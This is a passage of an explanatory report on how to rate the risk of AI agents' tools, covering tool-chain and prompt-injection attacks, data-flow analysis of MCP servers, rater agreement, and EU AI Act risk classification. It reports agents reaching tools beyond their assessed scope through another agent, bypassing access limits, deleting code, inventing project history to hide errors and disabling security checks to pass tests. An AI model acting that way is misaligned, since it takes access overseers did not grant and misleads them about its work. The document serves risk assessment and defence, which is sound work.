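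The researchers built a possible leak into every case, so these figures don't measure how often real assistants leak. But the models seldom held back a conclusion they could have left out. Telling four of the models to include only what the task required lowered the rate from 89.4% to 87.1%, or from 81.4% to 69.8% when the models reasoned before answering.

The expense assistant would probably pass both the trifecta and the Rule of Two, since it read no untrusted content. It accessed private data and sent a report to the right person, and the report's contents caused the harm.

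Attackers can also lead current agents to a harmful action through a chain of tool calls in which every call except the last looks harmless. Li, He and colleagues (2025) built 483 such chains in *STAC*, and eight agents completed the harmful final step 91.2% of the time on average.

### Do reviewers notice the path?

Raters in the main agreement studies labelled tools one at a time, so the results are little evidence of whether people notice combinations. The nearest evidence comes from tests of software. Zha and colleagues ran three existing security scanners on their 100 servers, and none reported any chains because, as configured, they examined each tool separately. An AI model given the same code but not SCAN-MCP's step-by-step method reported eight chains, six of them real.

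SCAN-MCP also missed some real chains. With its filters switched off, it found 27 real chains and another 69 that the analysts couldn't confirm. The unaided model had therefore found fewer than a quarter of the known chains, even though it had access to all the code.

People seem able to recognise a risky combination of tools once someone points it out. Reviewers checked 30% of Qiao and colleagues' cases, and on 94% of those they agreed with an AI judge about whether the conclusion was sensitive and followed only from several tools together. But every case had already passed a check for this, so the reviewers were confirming paths that others had found. Their agreement doesn't show whether they could find one such path among 19,600 sets of tools.

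Even a clear demonstration may not settle who should fix the problem. Zha and colleagues found that three tools in a popular browser-control server could together send a file from the user's computer to a stranger's website. The tools open a page, click a button and upload a file, all things a browser is supposed to do. The server's maker first replied that the problem was outside the project's security scope, then about two weeks later changed how the server handles uploads.

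### Tracking data instead of scoring tools

Data-flow analysis replaces the question of how risky a tool is with the question of where data can go. An analyst starts by listing what each tool brings in (its sources) and what it can send or change (its sinks). The office assistant's list might look like this:

| Tool | Sources | Sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Private messages, and outside text if strangers can write in | None |
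| Fetch a web page | Outside text | Data carried in the web request |
| Send an email | None | Any text, to any permitted address |
| Delete a file | None | Loss of the file |

The analyst then links two tools if the first one's output or side effects can feed the second or make it usable. A path that starts with outside text and ends in a harmful action is a possible problem. Unlike a risk level of "medium", it shows people what to test and then block, for instance by letting the agent email only colleagues.

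In SCAN-MCP, an AI model proposes the sources and sinks, citing lines of code, and then judges every ordered pair of tools. Fixed rules keep only the paths that start with untrusted input and end in a serious sink. Fifty tools make 2,450 ordered pairs. At the speed and price Zha and colleagues measured on a 22-tool server, checking them all would take about 18 minutes and cost around a dollar. That makes it practical for software to check every pair, even when there are too many for a person to review.

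The bigger obstacle is labeling which data are private, which sources outsiders can write to, where each tool can send things, and which files or databases the tools share. Tool descriptions are an unreliable source for some of these labels. In Zhao and colleagues' study, an AI model working from descriptions and documentation flagged 5,666 tools as potentially risky, but the researchers could confirm only 1,062 after running them. SCAN-MCP reads the tools' code instead, but it had to leave out about 11% of tools because it couldn't match them to any code.

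Zhao and colleagues' three reviewers reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72 when they checked the labels, which is higher than most of the figures for grading risk on several levels. But each reviewer saw the AI model's answer and reasoning before marking it right or wrong, which may have increased their agreement. Some labels, such as MCP's open-world hint, also depend on the deployment.

Existing analyses miss some data paths, and people still have to confirm the results. SCAN-MCP follows data only within a single server, but most complete paths probably run across several, judging by Zhao and colleagues' counts. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) identified 549 groups of suspicious paths across 15,452 server repositories. Manual review of the highest-risk results confirmed 118 vulnerabilities.

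Software can also track data while the agent works. It could mark everything from the inbox as private and refuse to email it outside the company. This is difficult because the data pass through an AI model, which can reword them. Once the model has read a web page, anything it writes could reflect that page, so a strict tracker would mark all its later output as untrusted and block a lot of legitimate email. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, tries to build such tracking into the agent. In 2025 Willison welcomed it as progress on prompt injection after two and a half years with little. But developers have to adopt defences like this when they build an application. Willison warns that users who connect tools from different makers themselves can stay safe only by avoiding the trifecta.

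### When the set of tools changes

A rating for a set of tools holds only for that set. Adding a tool to an agent that has 50 creates 50 new pairs and 1,225 new sets of three, even if the first 50 stay the same. MCP also lets a server change its list of tools while an agent is connected, so the set can grow without anyone at the company using the agent deciding to add a tool. New tools are also becoming quicker to make. Stein detected AI assistance in 62% of the MCP servers created in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

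Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a register of agents that updates itself. Software scans each agent's configuration after every change, recalculates its risk score, and suspends the agent if its AI model's developer releases a new version. The register also maps which agents rely on one another, so that if one fails a test, every agent that uses its output, directly or through others, is blocked. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked six.

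That containment follows from the rule itself, so the simulation doesn't test whether the map is complete, which is the harder part. Clinton describes a case in which the map would probably have been incomplete. Anthropic had built an agent to help with security incidents and given it three tools: reading internal logs, posting on the messaging service Slack and drafting documents. The security team judged that the agent read no untrusted content and could do little damage. In November 2025 Anthropic moved the agent to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any person had arrived. It then used Slack to ask another agent, which could write code, for a fix.

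A person reviewed the fix before it went live, and Clinton considers the outcome a success for the controls. But the assessment had covered three tools, and the agent had found a way to use a fourth through another agent. Although the Slack tool hadn't changed, it had become a route to everything the second agent could do. A map of declared connections wouldn't have included that route.

Rules for sets of tools can also fail when agents call one another. Suppose one agent reads web pages and writes summaries, while another reads the inbox and sends email. Each has only two of Willison's three properties, but if the second agent trusts the first one's summaries, the pair has all three. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes that companies check, when designing their systems, how the permissions of different agents might combine.

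A company could therefore record the tools, model version and reachable agents that each rating assumes, and let the rating lapse when any of them changes. In the Slack case, the new model would have triggered a review. The reviewers might still have given the same rating, because the tools and permissions had not changed and nobody had yet seen the agent ask for help. Clinton advises setting limits based on what an agent can reach rather than what its current model seems able to do.

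## What makes ratings more consistent?

An agent needs a new rating when it gains a tool or moves to a new model, but the rating is of little use if it depends on who the rater is. Raters might agree more often if they had less to judge, learned from the same examples or pooled their answers. Each of these remedies takes time or introduces new errors, and researchers have tested few of them on agent tools.

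### Asking for facts and deriving the level

A company can ask whether a tool changes anything, whether anyone can undo the change and whom it affects, instead of asking how risky the tool is. A written rule then turns the answers into a risk level. For example, a tool could be low risk if it changes and sends nothing, medium if someone can undo everything it does and the effects stay inside the company, and high otherwise.

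| Tool | Changes or sends anything? | Can anyone undo it? | Affects outsiders? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | No | Not applicable | No | Low |
| Delete a file that has a backup | Yes | Yes | No | Medium |
| Delete a file that has no backup | Yes | No | No | High |
| Email colleagues only | Yes | No | No | High |

The last row will annoy people, since most emails to colleagues are harmless. But they can now argue about one sentence of the rule, and any exception they agree on will apply to every tool. Whoever wrote the rule still had to judge how much it matters that an action can't be undone, but they made that judgment only once, and publicly. The drawback is that everyone who uses the rule repeats its mistakes, such as rating the inbox low no matter how private its messages are.

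*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a definition of this kind. It counted a tool as destructive if some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, so raters had to consider the worst case. Two AI models from different companies applied the definition to 366 MCP tools, with access to the source code. They agreed on 89% of the tools (kappa = 0.70). They agreed on 95% (kappa = 0.93) when identifying what kind of confirmation step, if any, the code contained.

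Whether an action can be undone is therefore partly a matter of judgment, even for a rater who can read the code. Two people also labelled 60 of the tools and agreed on joint answers. They felt sure about the destructiveness of 56 tools and disagreed with the models' final labels on five of those. In all five cases, the models had labelled an action destructive and the people thought it was reversible or harmless.

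Yao and colleagues also tested accuracy. They edited 20 tools so that they knew the right answer about confirmation in advance, then added four unedited tools and 30 servers written for the test. Both models classified all of them correctly. Researchers could test other ratings this way, but only on questions where they can set the right answer in advance.

Collecting the facts takes work because developers often don't supply them. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counted the hints on 98,291 MCP tools in July. Developers had filled in the destructive hint for 65.8% of them, but mostly for read-only tools, where it has no meaning. Only 12.9% had a usable answer. A tool's description can also differ from what its code does, so *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) advises companies to check that the two match before letting an agent use the tool.

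### What happened when analysts used a decision tree

SSVC, the decision-tree method for software flaws, applies the same idea, since an analyst's answers lead to one of four actions. CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* describes a pilot of the first version. Six analysts, using the same information sheet, assessed nine flaws, once as the software's supplier and once as an organisation that used it.

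| What the analysts decided | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Whether attackers are exploiting the flaw | 0.81 |
| How much control an attacker would gain | 0.68 |
| How exposed the system is | 0.48 |
| How valuable the product is to its supplier | 0.26 |
| How badly the organisation's mission would suffer | 0.15 |
| How badly people could be hurt | 0.12 |
| Result for the user organisation | 0.30 |
| Result for the supplier | 0.23 |

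The analysts agreed well about exploitation, which the information sheet covered directly, and hardly at all about harm. Because the tree combines all the answers, disagreement about harm also made the results less consistent. The test conditions favoured agreement, since five of the six analysts had designed the system and they calculated agreement only after a meeting where anyone could change an answer.

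The statistics understate how much the analysts agreed. The questions about mission and safety had five options each, and Fleiss' kappa counts two analysts who chose neighbouring options as disagreeing completely. CERT/CC also compared whole paths through the tree, so two analysts who reached the same action by different routes counted as disagreeing. In the supplier's role, no two analysts were ever more than one step apart on the final action. But the number of options can't explain all the disagreement, because the question about the product's value had only two.

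CERT/CC's *Worked Example* says analysts probably disagreed about one flaw, which let an attacker trigger doses from an insulin pump, because their information didn't cover whether a hospital could tell that its pumps were misbehaving. If it couldn't, the harm could be catastrophic instead of hazardous. CERT/CC made about ten changes after the pilot, including advice on gathering information about safety and mission. It removed the question about the product's value because it saw no clear way to fix that question. It didn't repeat the pilot, so nobody knows whether the changes helped.

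Extra questions also take time. According to CERT/CC's *Tree Customization*, the first tree for user organisations had 225 combinations of answers but only four actions, so analysts gathered evidence for fine distinctions that didn't change the decision. A company designing a tree for agent tools could start by listing the actions the company can take, such as letting a tool call run, asking a person or blocking the call, and then drop any question that never changes the action.

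### Examples, practice and decided cases

Anchored examples attach a real case to each level of a scale. On the five-point severity scale that Al Hasan and Biswas used for coding agents' failures, deleting 3,000 lines of working code is a 5, inventing a project history to hide errors is a 4, and switching off security checks to make a test pass is a 3. A rater can then compare a new incident with these cases instead of interpreting the word "critical". But an example's severity can depend on its setting. Wasting $2,400 on cloud services is also a 5 on this scale, though the loss might be minor for a large company.

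Training can produce very high agreement, as it did for Al Hasan and Biswas's annotators. But those annotators were agreeing with the lead author, and such training may teach people to reproduce one person's judgment, including its mistakes.

Practice seems to help raters more reliably than highlighting keywords for them. *Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2026) tested keyword-highlighting software with 389 people recruited online. The highlights didn't consistently improve accuracy, although they helped with some metrics, including Scope, and could make people more confident. Participants improved significantly on later tasks as they gained practice. Among working CVSS users, consulting the documentation was linked to modestly better scores.

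AI models can also learn from examples. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) had four older models answer SSVC's questions about 384 flaws. Prompts with worked examples generally produced more accurate answers. All four models still overestimated urgency more often than they underestimated it, and three recommended too strong an action more often than the right one.

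A library of decided cases could also make ratings more consistent, and device regulators already publish one. For CVSS, NIST publishes audits of the scores that outside organisations submit. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026) reports that 140 of 176 answers (79.5%) from HackerOne, which runs rewards programmes for finding flaws, matched NIST's own. NIST lists each disagreement and the reason for it. For one flaw, HackerOne rated the effect on confidentiality low, but NIST rated it high because the description gave "no limiting factors". Other raters can apply that reasoning to different flaws.

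A similar entry for an agent's tool might read: "This tool can delete files in one shared folder. The folder is backed up daily, and the backup was tested in October. The risk is medium because staff can restore the files within an hour." Someone would have to maintain the library and correct wrong entries, because raters would otherwise repeat the mistakes in similar cases.

### Averaging several raters

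If raters make independent mistakes, their average is more reliable than any one of them. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, set out and extend, predicts the improvement:

ρₙ = nρ₁ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ₁)

Here ρ₁ is the reliability of one rater and ρₙ is that of the average of n raters. Reliability in this formula means the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between tools. If ρ₁ is 0.5, the average of three raters has a reliability of (3 × 0.5) / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75, and the average of five has a reliability of 2.5 / 3 = 0.83.

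| Raters | Start from 0.3 | Start from 0.5 | Start from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The second and third raters help much more than the ninth and tenth. If one rater's reliability is 0.5, a company needs four raters to reach 0.8 and nine to reach 0.9. If each rating takes five minutes, nine people who each rate 500 tools will spend a total of 375 hours. The extra raters must also be of the same kind as the first. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the example of parents rating their own child, where there are no more parents to add. A company may likewise have only one person who understands its payroll system.

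The formula also assumes that raters' errors are uncorrelated. If raters share some mistakes, for example because they all trust vague descriptions, it overstates the reliability of their average. Suppose that real differences between tools and each rater's errors both have a variance of 1, so one rater's reliability is 0.5, and that the raters' errors have a correlation of 0.4. Averaging five raters reduces the error variance only to 0.4 + 0.6/5 = 0.52, so real differences account for 1/1.52 = 66% of the variation in the average, rather than the 83% the formula predicts. Even an unlimited number of raters would reach only 71%.

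The company wouldn't notice the problem by comparing its raters with each other. Their shared mistakes would raise the correlation between any two of them from 0.5 to 0.7, and anyone who treated 0.7 as the reliability of a single rater would calculate a reliability of 0.92 for the five together.

AI models share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority answer of 100 people as the standard. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes they were worth is:

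effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

At that correlation, no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent voters of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. Kohli tried established methods for weighting the votes, but across the datasets tested they recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. The comparison figure for people was 5.8 votes, but this favours people because it treats their majority answer as correct and so misses mistakes that most of them share.

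Better models may be less independent of each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two chatbot answers. Ten judges built from five small open models counted as about 3.5 independent votes. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but together counted as only 1.4. Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent votes. Compared with the three leading models alone, the mix raised the majority's accuracy from 68% to 71% on a set of safety questions, but lowered it from 93% to 92% on the general set.

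Neither study asked models to rate tools, so the exact numbers may differ for tools. Still, a company shouldn't count three matching AI ratings as three independent opinions. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking models against a small set of trusted answers to find the mistakes they share. For tools, people who know the systems could provide those answers.

### Settling disagreements without hiding them

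When raters disagree, someone has to choose a level. Li and colleagues reviewed only the ratings that differed widely, which saves work but misses tools that every rater gets wrong. Also reviewing a random sample of the unanimous ratings would catch some of these errors.

A company could also publish the individual ratings beside the final level. The median of five ratings is medium if everyone rates a tool medium, but also if two people rate it low, one medium and two high. A cautious team might require approval for a tool with the second set of ratings. CERT/CC's analysts kept their original answers on record when they changed their minds, which lets others see how much the discussion changed the answers.

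Leaving out disputed cases makes agreement look better than it is. In Li and colleagues' study, excluding the tools that needed review raises the models' alpha from 0.52 to 0.71 on one collection and from 0.86 to 0.90 on the other, although no model changed a rating.

### Rounding up when the description is unclear

Raters can agree to assume the worst when a description is unclear. This rule might have narrowed the gap between the models and the more cautious human rater in Li and colleagues' study. The rule has to define "unclear", or raters will disagree about when it applies. For example, it might tell them to treat an action as irreversible unless the description explains how to undo it.

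Yao and colleagues estimated the effect of requiring every application to ask the user for approval unless a tool is marked read-only or non-destructive. They paired 269 destructive tools with 25 applications that run agents. With the applications' default settings, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. The rule would reduce that share to 5.4%. The remaining cases are destructive tools that their developers marked as safe.

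The drawback is more needless prompts. Among tools that the researchers' software had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of tool-application pairs in which the user has to approve a call would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. These figures count pairs, not calls, so they don't show how many prompts a person would see in a day. The software had also missed most destructive tools. Including those raises the unapproved share to at least 10.6%, across a wider group of 41 applications and development kits.

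Whether the extra prompts are worthwhile depends on how often they prevent harm. Suppose answering one takes ten seconds of an employee's time, worth about 17 cents, and a wrong deletion costs $500. If people catch 60% of wrong deletions, asking pays off as long as at least one call in 1,800 is wrong. If constant prompts make people careless and they catch only 10%, asking pays off only if at least one call in 300 is wrong. Rounding every rating up can therefore make people less careful with the approvals that matter most.

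### How much consistency is enough?

Rough labels can be good enough when they are used only as advice. Parkinson and colleagues tested whether agents choose less powerful tools if each tool's description ends with a privilege label, such as "administer, cost 8/10". They ran eight models through 544 tasks that offered both ordinary and over-powerful tools. Every ordinary tool failed the first time the agent called it, which gave the agent a reason to try a more powerful one.

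The labels reduced how often agents used an over-powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. The largest fall was for Qwen3.5-397B, from 38.4% to 19.1% of tasks. Labels in the same format that gave the tool's typical response time didn't reduce this use for any model.

The researchers then tried other labels with two small models on 100 of the tasks. The table shows how often each model turned to an over-powerful tool too early.

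| Label | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 55% |
| Class and cost | 40% | 39% |
| Class and cost, with 30% of costs random | 38% | 44% |
| Low, medium or high cost | 37% | 32% |
| Class only | 40% | 56% |

The rate still fell by 15 and 11 points when 30% of the ratings were replaced with random numbers. Three coarse levels appeared to work at least as well as a ten-point scale, but the test had only 100 tasks and margins of error of about nine points either way.

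This result doesn't mean that a company can tolerate 30% errors in its risk ratings. The class labels stayed correct, and before the researchers added the noise, the costs had separated ordinary from over-powerful tools in every task. Random errors also leave most of the tools in a task correctly labelled, whereas a rater who underrates every database tool could mislead the agent about all the database tools available to it. For most models, the labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. The labels clearly reduced early use without disrupting the task on six models, but on four of those, the share of tasks completed without an over-powerful tool changed by less than three percentage points. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege necessary worked better, raising that share for Qwen3.5-397B from 18.8% to 51.1%.

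Ratings that trigger controls need to be more reliable than advisory labels. Before using ratings this way, a company could have two people independently rate 100 of its tools, apply its rule for assigning controls to each set of ratings, and count how many tools end up with different controls. That count is easier to act on than a kappa because, if 12 tools differ, managers can look at those 12 and decide whether they could accept either outcome.

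### Checking ratings against what goes wrong

Consistent ratings can still be wrong, so a company also needs to check them against actual incidents. It would record every call, the tool's risk rating at the time, and any incident, then compare the number and cost of incidents per 10,000 calls at each rating. If high-risk tools cause no more harm than medium-risk ones, either the ratings are poor or the controls are working.

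Near misses help show whether a tool has few incidents because it is low-risk or because people refused the harmful calls. Suppose that high-risk tools, which need approval, cause two incidents in 10,000 calls, and medium-risk tools, which don't, cause five. If people also refused 30 high-risk calls that would have done damage, the high-risk tools would have caused 32 incidents without approval. Someone has to judge what each refused call would have done, preferably without knowing the tool's risk level. Restored backups and recalled payments are also useful near misses because they show where a mistake got past the approval step.

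Estimating how often a rare harm occurs takes a lot of data. If a tool has run 300 times without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as 1 in 100 calls, at the usual 95% confidence level. Companies would probably have to pool their records to learn much about any single tool.

Public data on agents still fall far short of the list of exploited flaws that Koscinski and colleagues used. The closest equivalent is Al Hasan and Biswas's collection of 547 incidents, which they filtered from 16,586 reports on GitHub. It includes 100 cases of agents bypassing access limits, 44 of leaked secrets and 134 of destructive operations, which would make it hard to justify rating file deletion at the lowest level.

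People are more likely to report a deleted project than a small mistake. Public reports also often leave out the user's instructions, so a researcher may not know how much authority the agent had. Companies that run agents could fill these gaps from their own logs if they keep each tool's old rating when they assign a new one.

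## What happens to risk-tiered regulation when ratings disagree?

A company that rates one of its own tools badly can correct the rating the next day. A mistake is more serious when a law attaches duties to the rating, because a developer may pay for safeguards it doesn't need or release a dangerous system without any checks. The best-known law of this kind, the EU AI Act, sorts AI systems into four levels: prohibited, high-risk, subject to transparency duties (such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot), and a remainder with almost no duties.

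### How a small difference becomes a large one

If a law treats every system that scores 70 or more out of 100 as high-risk, a small disagreement between raters can change a developer's legal duties. When one rater gives a system 69 and another gives it 71, the developer has no special duties under the first score and the full set under the second. A much larger disagreement, such as 5 versus 65, doesn't affect the developer's duties because both scores are below 70.

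Complying with the AI Act can be expensive for a small company. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a study of German startups, cites a 2021 estimate that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to comply for one product. Median total funding ranged from €1.4 million to €2.4 million across the risk classes, so the first year would use up about 9% to 22% of what a median startup had raised. The estimate predates the final law, and real costs may be quite different.

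Some schemes magnify errors further by combining ratings. In the framework by Liu and colleagues, a group of agents gets the highest tier of any agent in it. If a rater has a 5% chance of wrongly putting each harmless agent in the high tier, and the errors are independent, a group of ten harmless agents has about a 40% chance of being rated high.

### 1,000 systems, 100 of them high-risk

In a hypothetical example of ordinary rating errors under a tiered rule, 100 of 1,000 AI systems are truly high-risk. Raters catch 70% of those and correctly clear 95% of the rest.

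| | Flagged as high-risk | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly high-risk | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Not high-risk | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

Thirty high-risk systems reach the market without the safeguards lawmakers intended for them. Forty-five developers pay for safeguards their systems don't need, and those systems make up 39% of the 115 that raters flagged. At the lower cost estimate, the 45 developers would together spend about €9.7 million in the first year.

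These error rates are not unusually bad. Two raters this accurate, making independent mistakes, would agree on 87% of the systems, with a kappa of 0.37. That is close to the figures for the specialists who classed health apps and for Li and colleagues' human rater. Many other combinations of errors would give the same kappa, so this doesn't show how accurate those people were. The two raters would disagree about roughly 128 of the 1,000 systems, and the duties of those systems' developers would depend on which rater they got.

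The results also depend on how common high-risk systems are. In 2021 the European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, while the appliedAI Institute judged that about 25% of the startups it could classify were high-risk.

| Truly high-risk | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged systems that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 48 | 58% |
| 10% | 30 | 45 | 39% |
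| 15% | 45 | 43 | 29% |
| 25% | 75 | 38 | 18% |

Telling raters to be stricter means they miss fewer high-risk systems but wrongly flag more of the others. If they caught 90% of the original 100 high-risk systems but cleared only 85% of the other 900, they would miss 10 and wrongly flag 135, which is most of the 225 systems they flagged.

### How the EU AI Act decides what is high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Or it can have one of the specific uses listed in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, describe this list of uses as exhaustive,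 though the Commission can amend it.

Lawmakers therefore made most of the risk judgment in advance. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that their assessment was abstract and that providers (the companies that develop AI systems or put their name on them) still have to judge where their own systems fit. But a provider mainly has to decide what a system is for, which is usually easier than deciding how dangerous it is. For example, the list includes software that scores a person's creditworthiness but not software that scores only companies.

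The judgment returns with an exemption that providers can claim for themselves. A system with a listed use escapes the high-risk class if it does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make

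A system needs to meet only one condition to qualify for the exemption, and the provider doesn't have to show separately that it is low-risk. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. In one of the Commission's examples, software that files visa documents into fixed folders could qualify, but not if it also labels documents "useful" or "less useful". That distinction is clear enough, but others will be harder to draw because all the conditions concern whether a system materially influences a decision, and a summary that leaves out one document could do that without labelling anything.

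The Commission's view is that human supervision doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. DIHK, which represents German chambers of commerce, wants systems with human oversight to generally be classed as not high-risk. DIHK is right that a supervised system may do less harm than an unsupervised one. But its rule would require raters to judge how good the supervision is, and Yan's experiment showed how much people can let through.

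A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities can then re-examine the class, order the provider to comply, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The guidelines, like the manual for medical devices, are not binding.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Garrigues. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, confirms that the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and by October only one, on quality management, had appeared. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded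 (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt its final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### Where agents and general-purpose tools fit

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that an agent's risk class under the AI Act depends on where people use it, not on how it works. Ranking agents by class can therefore give a very different order from ranking them by the risk of their tools. An agent with a single read-only tool is high-risk if its job is to rank job applicants, while an office assistant isn't high-risk just because it has a shell that could wipe the company's servers. The Act deals mainly with harm to people's health, safety and rights, so a company that wants to protect its files still needs its own ratings.

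General-purpose agents are hard to rate by purpose because their makers may not declare a specific one. Under the European Commission's draft, a system presented as useful for almost anything counts as intended for the listed uses too, and is therefore high-risk, unless the provider consistently excludes them. Excluding hiring in the terms of service won't help a provider whose advertisements show the agent screening job applicants. Raters will have to weigh a provider's whole presentation, and two raters could easily interpret the same website differently.

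The customer can also change the risk class. If the company that bought the office assistant starts using it to rank applicants, the company may have changed the assistant's intended purpose, in which case it would take on the duties of a provider. An employee could cause this with one request, perhaps without knowing that the law applies.

The Commission assesses a system made of several parts as a whole. Suppose one agent sorts job applications into folders, a second summarises them and a third recommends whom to interview. The first could qualify for the exemption on its own, but loses it because the three together influence a hiring decision. The rule correctly avoids rating components one at a time, but the draft is less clear about its limits. One paragraph applies the rule to linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose, while another can be read as denying the exemption to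 any part of an agentic system. A provider and an authority could therefore cite different paragraphs to support opposite conclusions about whether a component is exempt.

### Do people and models choose the same class?

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), from a German initiative that promotes AI in business, tried to class 106 systems for ordinary business functions under drafts of the law. It put 19 in the high-risk class and 44 in the low-risk class, and thought that one might be prohibited. The class of the other 42 (40%) was unclear, so the share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

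appliedAI's doubts were mostly about what terms meant, such as "safety component" or acting "on behalf of" a public authority. Some of these now have answers. For example, appliedAI didn't know how to treat companies that must by law look for money laundering. The Commission's draft says that an accounting firm doing so acts on its own behalf, which keeps its software out of the law enforcement category. Since the study gives one result per system, the 40% measures how often the rules left appliedAI unsure, not how often two raters would have disagreed.

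The appliedAI Institute for Europe repeated the exercise under the final law with 628 startups and 2,451 uses of AI. Five AI models voted on the risk class of each use, two reviewers checked the results, and each startup received the class of its riskiest use. The researchers couldn't classify 69 startups (11%), usually because the class depended on details missing from public descriptions. For example, battery-monitoring software could be high-risk if it performs a safety function.

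For the other 559 startups, the models' class matched the final one 89.6% of the time (a kappa of about 0.84). The reviewers overturned 55 of the models' 197 high-risk labels but never moved a startup up into the high-risk class. The models may have been cautious and missed nothing, or the reviewers may have rarely questioned a "low-risk" label that came with a plausible explanation, because they saw the models' answer before giving their own. The 89.6% also leaves out the 69 hardest cases. Counting those as failures would lower it to about 80%.

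A model erred in the other direction in *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), which compared its classifications of 138 uses of AI with those of a group of people. They agreed on 90%. The people thought they had too little information to classify the other 14, and the model called all of them low-risk. A provider in a hurry could make the same mistake of treating missing information as evidence of safety.

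*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested a model on classifying artificial scenarios by risk. The model identified 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of those it labeled high-risk were correct. The 82% would fall if high-risk systems were rarer than in the test, as the 1,000-system example shows. The model had more trouble separating systems with transparency duties from those with minimal risk, which the law defines less clearly.

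Developers have difficulty too. For *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) built a web tool that leads users through the AI Act's rules one question at a time, and 78 employees of a large company used it to classify their own systems. In the main trial, 21 of 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about other EU product laws, which requires knowing when each of 20 laws demands an outside assessment. In an earlier trial with 11 people, several considered possible misuse of their system when asked about its intended use, which often led them to the wrong class. Each person classified a different system, so the study can't show whether two employees would agree on the same one.

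The closest figure for lawyers measures agreement on the next step, deciding whether a system meets the high-risk requirements. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts scored each system description after training, with an alpha of 0.651. Two of the experts were consistently stricter or more lenient than the others, and excluding them raised alpha to 0.786. One credit-scoring system received scores of 1, 5 and 5. So people who agree that a system is high-risk might still disagree about whether it meets the requirements.

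The most direct test would have several lawyers independently classify the same systems under the final law, but apparently nobody has published one. It would cost little compared with the compliance costs that depend on the result.

### What providers gain from the lenient reading

The company that would pay to comply with a high-risk classification is also the first to decide whether it applies. Suppose compliance costs €216,000, and a provider caught using too low a class would lose €2 million in fines and rushed repairs. The lower class then has the lower expected cost unless the chance of getting caught is above about 11%. A provider can reach that class without lying, by resolving each honest doubt in its own favour.

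The public register is a partial defence because it shows authorities and customers which providers have claimed the exemption. But it covers only providers that accept their system has a listed use. A provider that describes its system's purpose narrowly enough to stay off the list doesn't have to register, so its bolder reading of the rules is harder to detect.

appliedAI assumed in 2023 that companies would do the opposite and choose the high-risk class when in doubt. That may be true of a bank with a large legal department and a reputation to protect, and less true of a startup with a year's money left. There is no good evidence either way yet, since the duties haven't started. Over-caution has its own cost, because appliedAI reports hearing from vendors that companies were already reluctant to use AI that might turn out to be high-risk.

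Differences between countries could add to the problem. A system's class is supposed to hold across the EU, but national authorities do much of the checking, and the appliedAI Institute warns that they may interpret the law differently. National authorities already differ in this way over health apps. If one authority accepts a reading that others reject, providers have a reason to establish themselves in that authority's country.

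The 2026 amendments may help, since they give the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The institute also recommends that authorities make fines a last resort and give credit for good faith. That seems fair to startups facing unclear rules, but it also lowers the risk of being fined for choosing the lenient reading.

### Rules that don't depend on a judgment of risk

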